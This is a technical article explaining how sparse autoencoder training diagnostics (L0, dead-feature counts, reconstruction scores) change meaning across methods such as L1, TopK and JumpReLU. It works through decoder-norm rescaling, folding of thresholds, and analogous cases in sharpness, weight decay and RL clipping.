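# How training diagnostics in interpretability research lose their meaning when the method changes

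## Sparse autoencoders and the three numbers watched during training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger AI model as a sum of a few features, picked from a set that may number in the millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs because raw activations are hard to read. During training, almost every codebase logs how many features fire on a typical input (L0), how many features have stopped firing (dead features) and how closely the SAE's output matches the original activations (a reconstruction score). Researchers use these numbers to decide whether to change a setting, repair a run or end it. The numbers came into use with one design of SAE, and that design has changed several times since 2023.

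### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each number is the activation of one neuron. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

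The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, that is, its own weighted combination of neurons. The directions overlap, but the overlap does little harm so long as only a few concepts are present at a time. If the hypothesis is right, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is approximately a sum

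$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The features outnumber the neurons. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features.

With more unknowns than equations, the sum has no unique solution, so the sparsity requirement determines which solution is preferred. For example, a toy layer might have two neurons and three feature directions of length one: $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2=(0,1)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3=(0.6,0.8)$. The activation $\mathbf{x}=(1.2,1.6)$ equals both $1.2\,\mathbf{d}_1+1.6\,\mathbf{d}_2$ and $2\,\mathbf{d}_3$. Both descriptions are exact, but an SAE's training favours the second because it uses one feature instead of two.

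Researchers don't know whether a language model contains a definite list of such directions, and Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about it. Researchers can be certain of the "true features", the directions that SAE features are supposed to match, only in synthetic data, where the experimenter chose the directions. For real models, they have to judge an SAE by indirect signs.

### The original design

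The SAE of Bricken and colleagues has an encoder, which computes feature activations, and a decoder, which turns them back into an activation vector:

$$\boldsymbol{\pi} = W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e, \qquad \mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

The matrix $W_e$ has one row per feature. Multiplying it by the input gives each feature a score, its pre-activation $\pi_i$. The ReLU function replaces negative scores with zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. The columns of $W_d$ are the decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights and the biases $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ to minimise, on average over the data,

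$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1, \qquad \text{with } \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2 = 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all feature activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. In the toy layer, the two-feature description of $\mathbf{x}$ has an L1 sum of 2.8 and the one-feature description has a sum of 2, so the penalty favors the one-feature description. Decoder vectors must have length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate.

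The L1 penalty was meant to reduce the number of active features, but it also makes the activations of the remaining ones too small. If only $\mathbf{d}_3$ is active on $\mathbf{x}$, the loss is $(2-f_3)^2+\lambda f_3$, which is smallest at $f_3 = 2-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the loss is minimized at an activation of 1.9, although the correct one is 2. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and much of the later redesign of SAEs was an attempt to remove it.

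### Four sparsity rules

L0 is the number of active features, which researchers would like to control. Because L0 changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for training, so the L1 penalty is used instead. Three later designs control L0 in other ways.

The L1 method uses a plain ReLU encoder, $f_i=\max(0,\pi_i)$, and its loss includes the penalty $\lambda\sum_i f_i$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

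**TopK.** In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) dropped the sparsity penalty and kept only the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input: $\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{TopK}(\boldsymbol{\pi})$. The researcher chooses $k$, and the main loss is the reconstruction error alone.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies TopK selection to a whole batch. The encoder keeps the $B\times k$ largest activations from a batch of $B$ inputs, so the number of active features can vary widely between inputs. After training, a single threshold replaces this selection. The threshold is $\theta=\mathbb{E}[\min\{f_{ij}: f_{ij}>0\}]$, the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over several batches.

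**JumpReLU.** In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) gave each feature its own learned threshold: $f_i=\pi_i$ if $\pi_i>\theta_i$, and zero otherwise. The loss directly penalises the number of active features, $\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$. Because the activation and the penalty both jump at the threshold, they trained the thresholds with a straight-through estimator, which replaces the true derivative with an artificial slope in a narrow window around each threshold.

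To illustrate the rules, suppose an SAE with four features has pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 on input A, and 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −1.0 on input B.

| Rule | Active on A | Active on B | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.9, 0.3 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.9 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

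In practice each rule would also lead training to different weights, so the pre-activations would not stay the same from row to row.

No design has displaced all the others. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to a widely used training library, marks L1 and TopK as legacy architectures and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU. L1 was still the default in an earlier guide, SAELens' *Training SAEs*. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies JumpReLU to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. JumpReLU recipes also differ from one another. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs with decoder vectors of length one, as in 2023. The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) does not fix those lengths, and it replaces the L0 penalty with a smooth function that levels off for strongly active features. A researcher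 who switches or updates codebases therefore often changes the method.

### What the training loop computes

Training repeats one step many times: take a batch of activation vectors, encode and decode them, compute the loss, adjust the weights. Bricken and colleagues ran a million such steps on batches of 8,192 vectors. In condensed PyTorch code, the original design and its diagnostics look like this:

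```python
silent = torch.zeros(m)            # inputs seen since each feature last fired

for x in batches:                  # one activation vector per row
    f = torch.relu((x - b_dec) @ W_enc + b_enc)
    x_hat = f @ W_dec + b_dec
    error = ((x - x_hat) ** 2).sum(dim=1)
    loss = error.mean() + lam * f.sum(dim=1).mean()

    optimizer.zero_grad(); loss.backward(); optimizer.step()
    normalize_rows(W_dec)          # decoder vectors back to length one

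    fired = f > 0
    L0 = fired.sum(dim=1).float().mean()
    silent = torch.where(fired.any(dim=0), 0, silent + len(x))
    n_dead = (silent >= window).sum()
    fvu = error.sum() / ((x - x.mean(dim=0)) ** 2).sum()
```

L0 is the number of nonzero activations on each input, averaged over the batch. If it is too high, the researcher raises the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 gives a typical example, from SAEs with 131,072 features on a one-layer model. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 5 to 10 lowered L0 from 99.6 to 38.7 to 20.1, but increased the squared error from 3% of the baseline to 7% and then 13%.

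To track dead features, the training loop counts the inputs since each feature last fired. A feature that hasn't fired within some window counts as dead. Dead features waste computation, and Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they took no countermeasures. A high number of dead features calls for a revival method. Bricken and colleagues checked at four points in training for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They pointed each one at an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly and gave it small encoder weights so that it would fire only weakly at first.

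The last line computes the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the squared error by the error from always predicting the mean activation. An FVU of 0.07 means that the SAE accounts for 93% of the variance. Another common score, loss recovered, measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions. Suppose the model's prediction loss is 3.0 and rises to 3.2 when the SAE's output replaces the activations, or to 10 when zeros replace them. The SAE has then recovered $(10-3.2)/(10-3.0)$, or 97%. Both scores depend heavily on their denominators. The researcher can stop the run when the training curve flattens; Rajamanoharan and colleagues inspected their training curves to confirm that their SAEs had converged by 8 billion tokens.

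Researchers do not treat these numbers as measures of how well an SAE serves its purpose. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that could serve as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found none satisfactory. One candidate, based on the total information in the SAE and the data, did not track how interpretable the features seemed. The team relied instead on a mix of reading features by hand, feature firing rates, reconstruction error and toy models with known answers. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, class reconstruction and sparsity as structural metrics, which show whether an SAE behaves as intended during training. They distinguish these from functional metrics. Structural metrics take little compute and are available at every step, so researchers base most day-to-day decisions on them.

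### How a diagnostic loses its meaning

A diagnostic supports decisions like those above only under certain assumptions about the method. Raising $\lambda$ because L0 is high assumes that $\lambda$ controls L0 and that each nonzero activation makes a real contribution to the output. Resetting the silent features assumes that the window was long enough for a rare but useful feature to activate. Reading an FVU of 0.07 as a good fit assumes that predicting the mean is a baseline worth beating. None of these assumptions appear in the code. The expression `f > 0` runs on any array of numbers, so after a method change it will still produce values, usually plausible ones, whether or not the assumptions hold.

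What goes wrong can be of three kinds, which call for different remedies.

The most familiar problem is a coding error, where the program does not compute what its author intended. In Anthropic's February *Circuits Updates* (2024), Conerly reports a bug in the team's implementation of ghost grads, a method that tries to revive dead features by sending them an extra training signal. At the start of training, the code marked every feature as dead, so every feature received the signal. When the team removed the bug, they found that it had been improving the training loss. Anyone relying on the loss curve to catch mistakes would have thought the faulty version was better. Still, a coding error has a definite fix, because the programmer knows what the code was meant to do.

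The definition of a dead feature can also change while the name stays the same and the code remains correct. In 2023, the team counted a feature as dead if it had not fired for 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors. By April 2024, the same team had shortened the window to 10 million and reported that fewer than 1% of features were dead. A feature that fires about once in 50 million inputs would usually count as alive under the older rule and dead under the newer one. The shorter window counts more features as dead, so it cannot explain why the 2024 figure is so low, but the two years' figures still measure different quantities and need to be recomputed under one definition before they are compared on a chart.

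A change in what a diagnostic means is hardest to notice when its formula stays the same, because the code has no bug and every automated test still passes. When Anthropic let decoder vectors take any length in 2024, a feature's contribution to the output became its activation multiplied by its decoder norm, so older scripts that read only the activation no longer measured that contribution. Changing the sparsity rule can also change what L0 means, even though its formula stays the same.

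*D-Scope* (2026), a study of SAEs on image-generating models, compares several ways of preprocessing the activations before they reach the SAE. In one layer, subtracting the mean lowers L0 from 92.7 to 67.3 under an L1 penalty but raises it from 51.0 to 111.4 under JumpReLU, compared with no preprocessing. Under TopK, L0 is 64.0 in all five variants because the experimenters set it to that value, so the constant L0 is not evidence that preprocessing leaves sparsity unaffected. Explained variance is also the same in all five TopK variants, at 0.9997, but the share of features in use ranges from 1.5% to 7.4%.

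### Setting, outcome and target

The same number can play different roles in different methods. L0, for example, has been a setting the researcher chooses, an outcome training produces, and a target the loss pushes on directly.

With an L1 penalty, the researcher sets $\lambda$, and the L0 that results also depends on the data, the number of features and the length of training. Anthropic mentions cases where training twice as long with half as many features cut L0 by 30% but changed the squared error and the L1 sum by less than 1%.

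With TopK, L0 is set in advance. BatchTopK sets only the average during training, so the number of active features varies between inputs. On GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues saw some inputs with a single active feature and others with more than 80. Once the fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, the average can vary too. It can drift away from $k$ on text unlike the training data, so a finished SAE's L0 is worth measuring on such text, even though it was not worth measuring during training.

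L0 is a target when the loss specifies a value for it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that JumpReLU training can use the penalty $\lambda(\|\mathbf{f}\|_0/L_0^{\star}-1)^2$, which grows as L0 moves above or below a chosen value $L_0^{\star}$. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a similar term. A measured L0 close to the target then shows that the optimisation worked, but reveals little about the data. The match need not be exact. Google's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT*, the download page for one set of these SAEs, labels each SAE by a target range, such as 30 to 60, and refers users to a configuration file for the exact figure. The ordinary JumpReLU penalty, $\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$, is a mixed case. It pushes L0 down without specifying a value, so the final L0 still depends on the data.

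When L0 is free to change during training, it can provide evidence about how many features are active in the data, which a fixed L0 cannot. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports results for JumpReLU SAEs trained on synthetic data in which an average input had 11 active true features. L0 settled near 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. A TopK run with $k=30$ on the same data would have had an L0 of 30, because TopK fixes L0 at $k$. The result comes from a toy problem and one training recipe, so it does not guarantee that L0 will settle at the right level in a language model.

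Every version of the loss minimises reconstruction error, so a low error is weak evidence that the features are the right ones. In the two-neuron example, both descriptions of $\mathbf{x}$ have an error of zero, and at most one of them matches how the data arose. The dead-feature count was at first only an outcome of training, which researchers corrected by hand. TopK and BatchTopK training now usually includes an auxiliary loss that trains dead features, typically 512 at a time, to reconstruct what the active ones missed, and Anthropic's 2025 recipe adds a small penalty on every feature that fails to fire. Both methods push the count down during training, and a feature can stop counting as dead without representing anything useful.

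## When weights can be rescaled without changing the output

Two SAEs can produce identical reconstructions on every input and still have different values on the same diagnostic. A feature's contribution to the output is its activation multiplied by its decoder vector, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. The original design prevented this by fixing every decoder vector at length one, but several later recipes let the lengths vary.

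### The free scale of each feature

Take a feature with encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, encoder bias $b_i$ and decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$. Pick any positive number $c$, multiply the encoder weights and bias by $c$, and divide the decoder vector by $c$. Because $c$ is positive, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and the two changes cancel:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(c\,\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+c\,b_i\big)\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+b_i\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

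The equation holds on every input, and each feature can have its own $c$. An SAE with 131,072 features therefore has 131,072 scales that the reconstruction error does not determine.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and a decoder norm of 1. Setting $c=0.1$ gives it an activation of 0.2 and a decoder norm of 10.

| Quantity | Decoder norm 1 | Decoder norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the contribution | 2 | 2 |
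| Count of activations above zero | 1 | 1 |
| Scaled activation | 2 | 2 |
| Raw L1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Count of activations above 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Rescaling does not affect any number computed from the reconstruction, including squared error, FVU and loss recovered. It also leaves L0, firing frequencies and dead-feature counts that test `f > 0` unchanged, because multiplying by a positive number never turns a positive activation into zero. It can change raw L1, average and maximum activations, counts above a fixed cutoff, and the results of any procedure that picks features by raw activation.

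Rescaling can change one diagnostic of a problem without changing another. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports two measures of shrinkage. The first divides the average L1 size of the reconstruction by that of the input, and rescaling changes neither. The second divides the L1 sum of a typical input's activations by the number of active features. In the example above, it would fall from 2 to 0.2, which looks like severe shrinkage although the output is the same. Both measures are sound in the paper's experiments, where the training code resets decoder norms to one after every step. Only the first would remain sound in a codebase that lets the norms vary.

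These results apply when an SAE's weights are rescaled after training. Scale does affect training, because the gradient for a feature's encoder weights is proportional to the length of its decoder vector. Two runs that start from equivalent weights at different scales can therefore produce SAEs with different L0 and errors.

### What an L1 penalty does to a free scale

If the loss penalises raw activations and nothing constrains the norms, training can lower the loss without improving anything. With $\lambda=0.2$, the feature in the table pays a penalty of 0.4 at norm 1, 0.04 at norm 10 and 0.004 at norm 100, while the reconstruction and L0 stay the same. To a researcher, the falling total loss would look like steady progress, and the falling raw L1 would suggest that the SAE was becoming sparser.

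Holding the decoder norms at one prevents this rescaling, and some recent SAEs still use the constraint. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Norms of decoder weights*, the user sjgerstner measured the decoder norms of Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, and found that all were within 0.00000024 of one. The user guessed that Google had normalised the weights after training. Google's account replied that the training code projects each decoder vector back to length one after every update, so that rescaling can't lower the sparsity penalty.

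That explanation fits an L1 penalty better than the JumpReLU method it describes. The L0 penalty of Rajamanoharan and colleagues counts active features, so it does not change when a feature's encoder weights, bias and threshold all shrink by the same factor, because the feature still fires on exactly the same inputs. Fixed norms are still useful for JumpReLU because they put all the thresholds in a common unit. The straight-through estimator supplies a gradient only within a window of set width, and without fixed norms that width would correspond to a different range of contributions for each feature.

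### The April 2024 change

In April 2024 Anthropic removed the constraint and changed the penalty to

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

Each term is now the activation multiplied by the length of the decoder vector, which is the size of the feature's actual contribution. In the example, the term is $2\times1$ before rescaling and $0.2\times10$ after, so lengthening the decoder vector no longer reduces the penalty.

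Any SAE with free decoder norms can be rescaled so that every norm equals one, without changing its reconstructions or its loss. The best achievable loss is therefore the same under the old constraint and the new penalty, so any benefit of the new penalty must come from how training gets there. Anthropic considered the new penalty the most important change to its method since 2023, though the team had not tested each of its decisions separately. To keep norms at one, the earlier method removed the part of each gradient that pointed along the decoder vector. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) conjecture that this added noise to the running averages kept by Adam, the standard optimiser, which could explain the benefit, but they did not isolate that effect in an experiment.

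The new penalty also changed the meaning of "activation". Anthropic wrote that a feature's activation was now conceptually $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ instead of $f_i$, but its formulas still used $f_i$ for the raw value. Its results include a column headed L1(f), with a value of 17.2 for the one-layer model at $\lambda=2$. The heading doesn't show whether the sum uses raw or scaled activations, which another team would need to know before comparing its own L1 with 17.2. The L0(f) column is unaffected because the number of nonzero activations is the same under both definitions.

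### Folding the norms back to one

To simplify its analysis code, Anthropic converts the trained SAE into the equivalent one with norms of one. This step, often called folding, is the rescaling above with $c$ equal to the decoder norm:

$$W_e' = W_e\,\|\mathbf{d}\|_2,\qquad \mathbf{b}_e'=\mathbf{b}_e\,\|\mathbf{d}\|_2,\qquad W_d' = \frac{W_d}{\|\mathbf{d}\|_2},\qquad \mathbf{b}_d'=\mathbf{b}_d$$

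Folding rescales each feature by its own norm, so the feature with activation 0.2 and norm 10 returns to activation 2 and norm 1. After folding, raw and scaled activations are equal, and scripts written for the 2023 design give correct results again. Diagnostics logged during training still come from the unfolded weights, so the average activation on a training chart can differ from the average measured on the saved SAE, even on identical data.

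Folding discards the decoder norms as separate information. This is harmless for an ordinary SAE, but crosscoders, a related tool, have several decoder vectors per feature, and researchers compare the norms of these vectors to find differences between two models.

With a ReLU encoder, folding leaves the output exactly unchanged. JumpReLU encoders compare each feature with a threshold, and TopK encoders compare features with each other, so folding must also preserve the results of those comparisons.

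### JumpReLU thresholds

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe uses JumpReLU with free decoder norms and repeats the previous year's folding instructions. The instructions list the encoder weights, encoder bias, decoder weights and decoder bias, but they omit the threshold, which the encoder compares with each raw pre-activation in the recipe's formula. Folding multiplies the pre-activation by the decoder norm, so the threshold must be multiplied by the same norm.

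For example, two features might each have a threshold of 1. Feature A has a decoder norm of 0.5 and a pre-activation of 1.5, and feature B has a decoder norm of 3 and a pre-activation of 0.5.

| State of the SAE | Feature | Pre-activation | Threshold | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before folding | A | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Before folding | B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Folded, threshold unchanged | A | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
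| Folded, threshold unchanged | B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Folded, threshold scaled | A | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Folded, threshold scaled | B | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

With the threshold unchanged, A switches off and B switches on. L0 is 1 both before and after the fold, so the standard sparsity diagnostic doesn't detect the problem, even though the reconstruction is now badly wrong. If the two decoder directions are perpendicular and the input consisted only of A's contribution, the squared error rises from 0 to $0.75^2+1.5^2$, or about 2.8. A researcher could catch the mistake by comparing the SAE's output on the same batch before and after folding. If they evaluated only the folded version, they could blame the higher error on the evaluation data.

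Anthropic's own loss function shows that threshold and activation share a unit. Its small penalty on features that fail to fire is

$$\lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\exp(t_i)-f_i\big)\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

where $\exp(t_i)$ is the threshold. The formula subtracts an activation from a threshold and multiplies the difference by the decoder norm. If folding scales both, the penalty keeps its value. If it scales only the activation, the penalty changes even though the SAE is supposed to be equivalent.

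The SAE stores $t_i$, the logarithm of the threshold, so multiplying the threshold by the norm means adding the logarithm of the norm to $t_i$. Features A and B both start at $t=0$ and should end at $-0.69$ and $1.10$, respectively. Code that mistakenly multiplied $t_i$ by the norm would leave both at zero.

Anthropic's code may contain a line that the written summary leaves out, but the omission still matters to people who build from the summary. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* notes that the January update came without sample code and that researchers largely ignored it until the method became available in SAELens.

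Even the threshold's starting value is ambiguous. Anthropic defines $t$ as a log threshold and gives its initial value as 0.1, which taken literally means a threshold of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. SAELens's example for this method sets `jumprelu_init_threshold` to 0.1. If that option sets the threshold itself, as its name suggests, the two starting values differ by a factor of about eleven. But Anthropic may have meant that the threshold, not its logarithm, starts at 0.1, in which case the two starting values match.

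The SAELens library folds decoder norms with a method called `fold_W_dec_norm`. In the library's 2025 code, the JumpReLU version of this method multiplies the encoder weights, encoder biases and thresholds by the decoder norms, as in the last two rows of the table.

### TopK by raw or scaled activation

TopK ranks features against each other instead of comparing each one with a threshold. Suppose two features have activations of 2 and 1 and decoder norms of 1 and 3, and the SAE keeps only one ($k=1$). Ranking by raw activation keeps the first feature, whose contribution has norm 2. Ranking by activation times decoder norm keeps the second, whose contribution has norm 3.

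The choice of which feature to keep changes the error but not L0, which is 1 either way. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and the input is exactly the sum of both contributions, dropping the second feature leaves a squared error of 9, while dropping the first leaves 4. When the directions overlap, the larger contribution is not always the better one to keep, but the comparison at least uses quantities in the same unit.

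Folding can therefore change the output of a TopK SAE that ranks by raw activation. In the example, the raw activations become 2 and 3, so the top-ranked feature changes from the first to the second. To prevent this, the TopK folding method in SAELens stops with an error unless the SAE ranks by scaled activation, because folding doesn't change that ranking.

Zhengfu He and colleagues trained 256 SAEs on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model. Their encoder selects the $k$ features with the largest product of activation and decoder norm, then passes the raw activations of those features to the decoder. After training, they fold the decoder norms to one and replace TopK with a threshold that keeps $k$ features active on average. Their folding formulas, like Anthropic's, cover the weights and the encoder bias without mentioning a threshold. The threshold needs no correction if it was chosen after folding,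 or before folding on activations scaled by the decoder norms, because it is then already in the right unit.

BatchTopK raises the same issue when a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule after training, as when SAELens saves a BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE. If training ranked activations scaled by their decoder norms, the threshold estimated from those batches applies to the scaled activations. The saved SAE must then either multiply its activations by the decoder norms before comparing them with the threshold or have decoder norms of one.

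### One name for two numbers

Multiplying the threshold by the decoder norm during folding is correct for the formula Anthropic published, but wrong for a library with a different convention. OpenMOSS's *Models*, part of the documentation for the training library that He and colleagues released, includes source code with an option called `sparsity_include_decoder_norm`, which is on by default. With this option on, the encoder multiplies each pre-activation by the decoder norm, applies the activation function and divides the result by the norm. A JumpReLU threshold in this library is therefore already in scaled units. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a feature has a pre-activation of 0.8 and a decoder norm of 0.5. Its scaled pre-activation is 0.4, so it stays off. Folding changes the pre-activation to 0.4 and the norm to 1, and the feature stays off as long as the threshold remains 0.5. Halving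 the threshold to 0.25, as the rule for Anthropic's formula requires, would switch the feature on.

OpenMOSS says the option prevents the model from lowering its L1 penalty by making activations smaller and decoder vectors longer. With a plain ReLU, this works only if the penalty also uses the scaled activations, because multiplying by a positive norm, applying ReLU and dividing by the norm gives the same result as ReLU alone. With TopK and JumpReLU, the option affects which features are active. OpenMOSS's newer documentation, *Sparse Dictionary Models*, still includes the option.

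A diagnostic can easily use the wrong version of an activation from the same encoder. The code stores its result in a variable named `feature_acts` and passes it through a hook, a point where other programs can read or alter the value. The hook comes before the division by the norm, but the function returns the value after the division. For the feature with a contribution of 2 and a decoder norm of 10, a script attached to `hook_feature_acts` reads 2, and a script that calls the encoder reads 0.2. Both scripts would report the same L0 but different values for average activation, L1 and counts of activations above 0.5, even though neither contains a coding error.

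### Cutoffs above zero

Rescaling does not change the number of activations above zero, but an activation of 0.0001 adds as much to that count as an activation of 10. Researchers can therefore have good reason to count a feature as active only when it exceeds some small positive value. Chaudhry and colleagues use a small constant $\epsilon$ this way in two metrics. Their L0 counts activations larger than $\epsilon$, and their dead-feature rate counts features whose largest activation over 10,000 training steps is no greater than $\epsilon$.

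Their cutoff has a stable meaning because they fix both the decoder norms and the length of the input vectors. If another team uses the metric in a codebase with free decoder norms, the count can miss features that still affect the output, and the size of the cutoff determines how easily this happens. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, a feature that contributes 1 to the output would need a decoder norm of 100,000 to drop out of the count, so the problem is mostly theoretical. With a cutoff of 0.5, a decoder norm just above 2 is enough.

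Decoder norms in that range are ordinary. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe starts decoder vectors at a length between 0.05 and 1, set by a rule based on the SAE's dimensions that the team called unprincipled. An activation of 0.5 at the start of training can therefore contribute anywhere from 0.025 to 0.5. He and colleagues start at $\sqrt{2/r}$, where $r$ is the ratio of features to input dimensions, so their norms begin at 0.5 for SAEs with $r=8$ and 0.25 for those with $r=32$. If a researcher applied the same raw activation cutoff to both at initialisation, the wider SAE's features would need only half the contribution to count as active. A chart comparing the two widths would then mix a real difference in sparsity with a difference in units.

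A metric can also depend on a cutoff that its name doesn't mention. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a LessWrong post, reports a metric from another group's code called Neuron Activity, which it says "seems to measure" how many neurons fire more than a threshold. The threshold could apply to how strongly a feature activates or to how often it fires. Decoder norms affect the result of a strength cutoff, but not a firing frequency that counts every activation above zero.

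Applying the cutoff to scaled activations keeps decoder norms from affecting the count. In the opening example, the scaled activation is 2 under both sets of weights, so it passes a cutoff of 0.5 in both SAEs. An automated test can confirm this by rescaling a few features at random and checking that the count stays the same.

### Rescaling the data

Scaled activations still depend on the size of the input vectors. Suppose a preprocessing change multiplies every input vector by $s$, and the SAE's biases grow by the same factor while its decoder norms stay at one. Feature activations and L1 then grow by $s$, and the squared error grows by $s^2$. L0 does not change, and neither does FVU, because its numerator and denominator both grow by $s^2$. Since the squared error and L1 scale differently, the researcher has to multiply $\lambda$ by $s$ to preserve the balance between error and sparsity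 in the loss.

Anthropic handles this by multiplying each dataset by a constant so that its vectors have an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is their dimension. The stated aim is to make $\lambda$ comparable across models of different sizes. Other constants in the 2025 recipe, such as the width of the straight-through window, also depend on this convention. The SAELens example includes a warning that Anthropic's settings assume normalised activations, so copying them without normalising means training with a different method.

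After training, users generally want an SAE that accepts the model's original activations. The OpenMOSS library absorbs the normalisation constant into the weights, and feature activations then reflect the original scale, according to its documentation. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, training inputs have an average length of 64. If the original vectors had an average length of 16, every feature activation becomes a quarter of its training value. An activation shown as 2 on the training dashboard becomes 0.5 in the finished SAE and no longer exceeds a cutoff of 0.5.

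A JumpReLU threshold must shrink by the same factor of four. The OpenMOSS conversion method, as documented, adjusts the biases and decoder weights but not the threshold. Unless another part of the program does so, a JumpReLU user would have to adjust the threshold by hand. As with folding, comparing reconstructions on one batch before and after the conversion would show whether the output is preserved.

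A cutoff can account for both kinds of rescaling if it applies to a feature's contribution as a fraction of the input's length. With a cutoff of 1%, a feature must contribute at least 0.64 when the input has length 64 and at least 0.16 when it has length 16.

### Precedents from ordinary training

The same difficulty arose well before SAEs with sharpness, a measure of how quickly a network's loss rises when its weights move away from a minimum. Many researchers took flat minima as a sign that a network would perform well on new data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used the ReLU rescaling to show that common measures of sharpness can take almost any value for the same function. For example, consider a network with two weights whose output is $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ and whose loss at $x=1$ is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The second derivative of the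 loss with respect to $w_1$ is $2w_2^2$. It equals 2 when both weights are 1, and 200 when $w_1=0.1$ and $w_2=10$, although the network computes the same function in both cases. Flatness may still be linked to performance, but a measure of flatness has to account for the scale of the weights before it can be evidence of that link.

Weight decay lost its usual interpretation when normalisation layers became common. It penalises large weights, and the standard explanation was that smaller weights make the function simpler. But a normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard size, so multiplying the preceding weights by a positive constant doesn't change the output. Van Laarhoven, in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017), showed that the penalty then controls the effective learning rate instead of restricting the function. For plain gradient descent, the effective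 learning rate is proportional to the learning rate divided by the squared length of the weights, so halving the weights makes each step four times as large relative to the weights. A researcher who took a falling weight norm as a sign that the network was becoming simpler would be misreading a change in the effective learning rate.

A more recent case comes from reinforcement learning for language models, where the unit of measurement changed rather than the scale. These training methods compare the probability of a piece of text under the current model with its probability under the slightly older version that generated it. When the ratio leaves a permitted range, the method clips it, and that text stops contributing to the update. Researchers watch the fraction of clipped tokens because a sudden rise usually suggests that updates have become too large. GRPO, a widely used method, computes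 a ratio for each token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), by Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba, introduced GSPO, which computes one length-adjusted ratio for a whole response and clips all of its tokens together. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, yet it trained more efficiently. The two fractions can't be converted by multiplying by a constant, because one response outside the range can remove hundreds of tokens that GRPO would have clipped or kept individually. A healthy GSPO run would constantly exceed an alarm threshold set from GRPO runs, so the threshold has to be set again from GSPO runs.

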